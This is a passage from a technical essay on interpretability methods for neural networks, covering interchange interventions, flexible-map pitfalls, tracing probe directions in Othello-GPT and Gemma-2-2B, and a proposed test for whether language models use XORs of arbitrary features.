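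Despite this dispute, a patch is suspect if a single direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole component that contains it, or if removing the part of that direction that later layers cannot read eliminates the effect. Incidental functions make these checks more important because a readable but unused XOR varies with a feature and has no effect, so it could supply one half of a misleading direction. DAS optimizes for any direction that changes the output as predicted, so it may find the other half.

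### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

DAS swaps coordinates after a rotation, so it assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. Some features lie on circles or curves, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps between the activation and an algorithm's variables. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, so such a match is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

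The reason is roughly that an unrestricted map can work like a codebook. If different inputs have different activations, the map can look up which input produced an activation and calculate any variable the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, it can choose an activation that happens to produce the required output. The map then performs the computation attributed to the network. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which cannot work out who receives something. Their flexible maps still reached 100% on the usual score for swaps.

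The same difficulty arises with powerful probes, which can compute a feature instead of reading it. Similar remedies apply: researchers can run the search on an untrained copy of the network, test the map on new kinds of input, and prefer simple maps. But no principle determines how simple the map must be, and a linear map may miss a variable that the network stores along a curve. The result doesn't undermine the Othello experiments, because Nanda and colleagues took their directions from probes trained only to read the board and didn't search for directions that would produce the right moves.

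### Tracing where a probe direction comes from

Researchers can also study which earlier parts of the network produce a direction, rather than what later layers do with it. For empty squares in Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues calculated what the first layer's attention heads write when a square has been played, and compared it with the probe direction for that square being empty. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, so the probe mostly detects that attention has not copied a move on that square from earlier positions. Accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8% before those heads to 98.9% just after them.

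In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) automated the tracing for language models. They replaced each block of neurons with a transcoder, a sparse model that approximates the block's output as a sum of separate features. Existing methods trace how these features influence the next token. Palit and colleagues traced how they influence a probe's score, then compared features that mattered only for the score with those that mattered only for the token. These are the results of removing each group from Gemma-2-2B.

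| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| important only for the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| important only for the token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| important for both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

They conclude that separate mechanisms produce the concept's representation and the next token. Some of this separation follows from how the features were chosen, since the second row contains only features that the method had already judged unimportant for the next token. Testing only one token could also miss later uses of the concept. A model processing a harassment report may not need to represent a quotation as toxic to predict the word "removed", but may need to do so several words later. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features identified as important only for the truth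 probe left the probe's score almost unchanged, so the tracing does not always find what the probe depends on.

In Gemma-2-2B, probes were more accurate at layers where a few strong features dominated the traced circuit. Measurements of the circuit's structure predicted probe accuracy well (rank correlation 0.91), though for only four concepts. Tracing an XOR of unrelated features could help distinguish the proposed explanations. If the model computes the XOR for a purpose, a few features that respond to the combination might dominate the trace. If the XOR is a by-product of many neurons, the trace should be spread thinly over features that serve other functions. Even a concentrated trace would not show that later layers use the XOR, because the trace covers only upstream computation.

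### A test for an XOR

An ideal test would change the XOR of "Alice" and "not" while leaving both features as they are. Ordinary patching cannot do this, because any source text with the same values of *a* and *b* also has the same XOR. One has to construct the change from average activations. Write $\mu_{01}$ for the average activation when *a* is false and *b* is true, and so on. With balanced data, the difference between the averages with the XOR true and false is

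$$\delta_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{01} + \mu_{10} - \mu_{00} - \mu_{11}\right).$$

One can flip the XOR by adding $\delta_x$ where the XOR is false and subtracting $\delta_x$ where it is true. If this changes the readings for *a* or *b*, subtracting enough of their directions from $\delta_x$ cancels the change. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) finds in a simplified model that changing one feature works more cleanly when the features' directions overlap less, so other features are worth checking too.

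Changing the XOR reading by 1 while holding the readings of *a* and *b* fixed must change the AND reading by ½ in the opposite direction, because *a* XOR *b* equals *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*). The OR reading changes by ½ in the same direction as the XOR reading.

| *a*, *b* | XOR reading | AND reading | OR reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → −½ | 0 → ½ |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → ½ | 1 → ½ |
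| 1, 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → ½ | 1 → 1½ |

The pattern across the cases can still distinguish these functions. An output that depends on the XOR should change in all four cases. If the output depends on whether the AND exceeds ½, it should never change when both features are false, because the push only moves the AND further below the threshold. If it depends on the OR in the same way, it should never change when both are true. Doubling the push moves the values of ½ to 0 or 1, which makes the other cases clearer.

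Deciding which output to measure is harder. This XOR has no obvious use, so the concept gives no basis for predicting the next word. One could measure how much the push changes the probabilities of all possible next words, then compare that with the effect of pushes of the same length along random directions and other arbitrary XORs. One could also give the XOR a use by showing the model examples labeled according to it, then asking for the label of a new statement. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, the post that reported Marks's experiment, proposed a related test of whether deleting the XORs makes the model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Success on such a task would show that the model can use the XOR, though not that it does so in ordinary text.

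The XOR of "true" and "negated" would be a natural positive control, because a model probably needs it to judge negated statements. With that control, the main outcomes would mean the following.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The control works, but the arbitrary XOR does no more than comparison pushes | Later layers probably make little use of the XOR at this layer on these texts |
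| Neither works | The method failed, so there is no conclusion about use |
| The output changes as the XOR predicts in all four cases | Later layers respond to the XOR and may use it normally |
| The output changes in every case except both false, or in every case except both true | Later layers probably use the AND or the OR, and the XOR is a by-product |
| Fluency or unrelated answers suffer | The push is too large or changes other features |

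The third outcome would need a further check, because the push creates a combination of readings that no text can produce, and a normally inactive part of the network might respond to it. One could fix the XOR coordinate at its average during ordinary runs and see whether the output changes. If the push has a strong effect but fixing the coordinate has none, the network probably does not use the XOR in ordinary runs.

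Nobody seems to have reported this test for an arbitrary XOR in a language model. The nearest result is from Othello-GPT, where "mine" is the XOR of a disc's colour and whose turn it is. Adding the "mine" direction changed the predicted moves as the rules require. But "mine" is not an arbitrary XOR, because legal moves depend on whose disc is on each square. Linear probes also read absolute colour poorly, so there was no equally clear record of the disc's colour to counteract the edit. For "Alice" and "not", the activations would still carry both original features after the edit, and later layers could keep using them.
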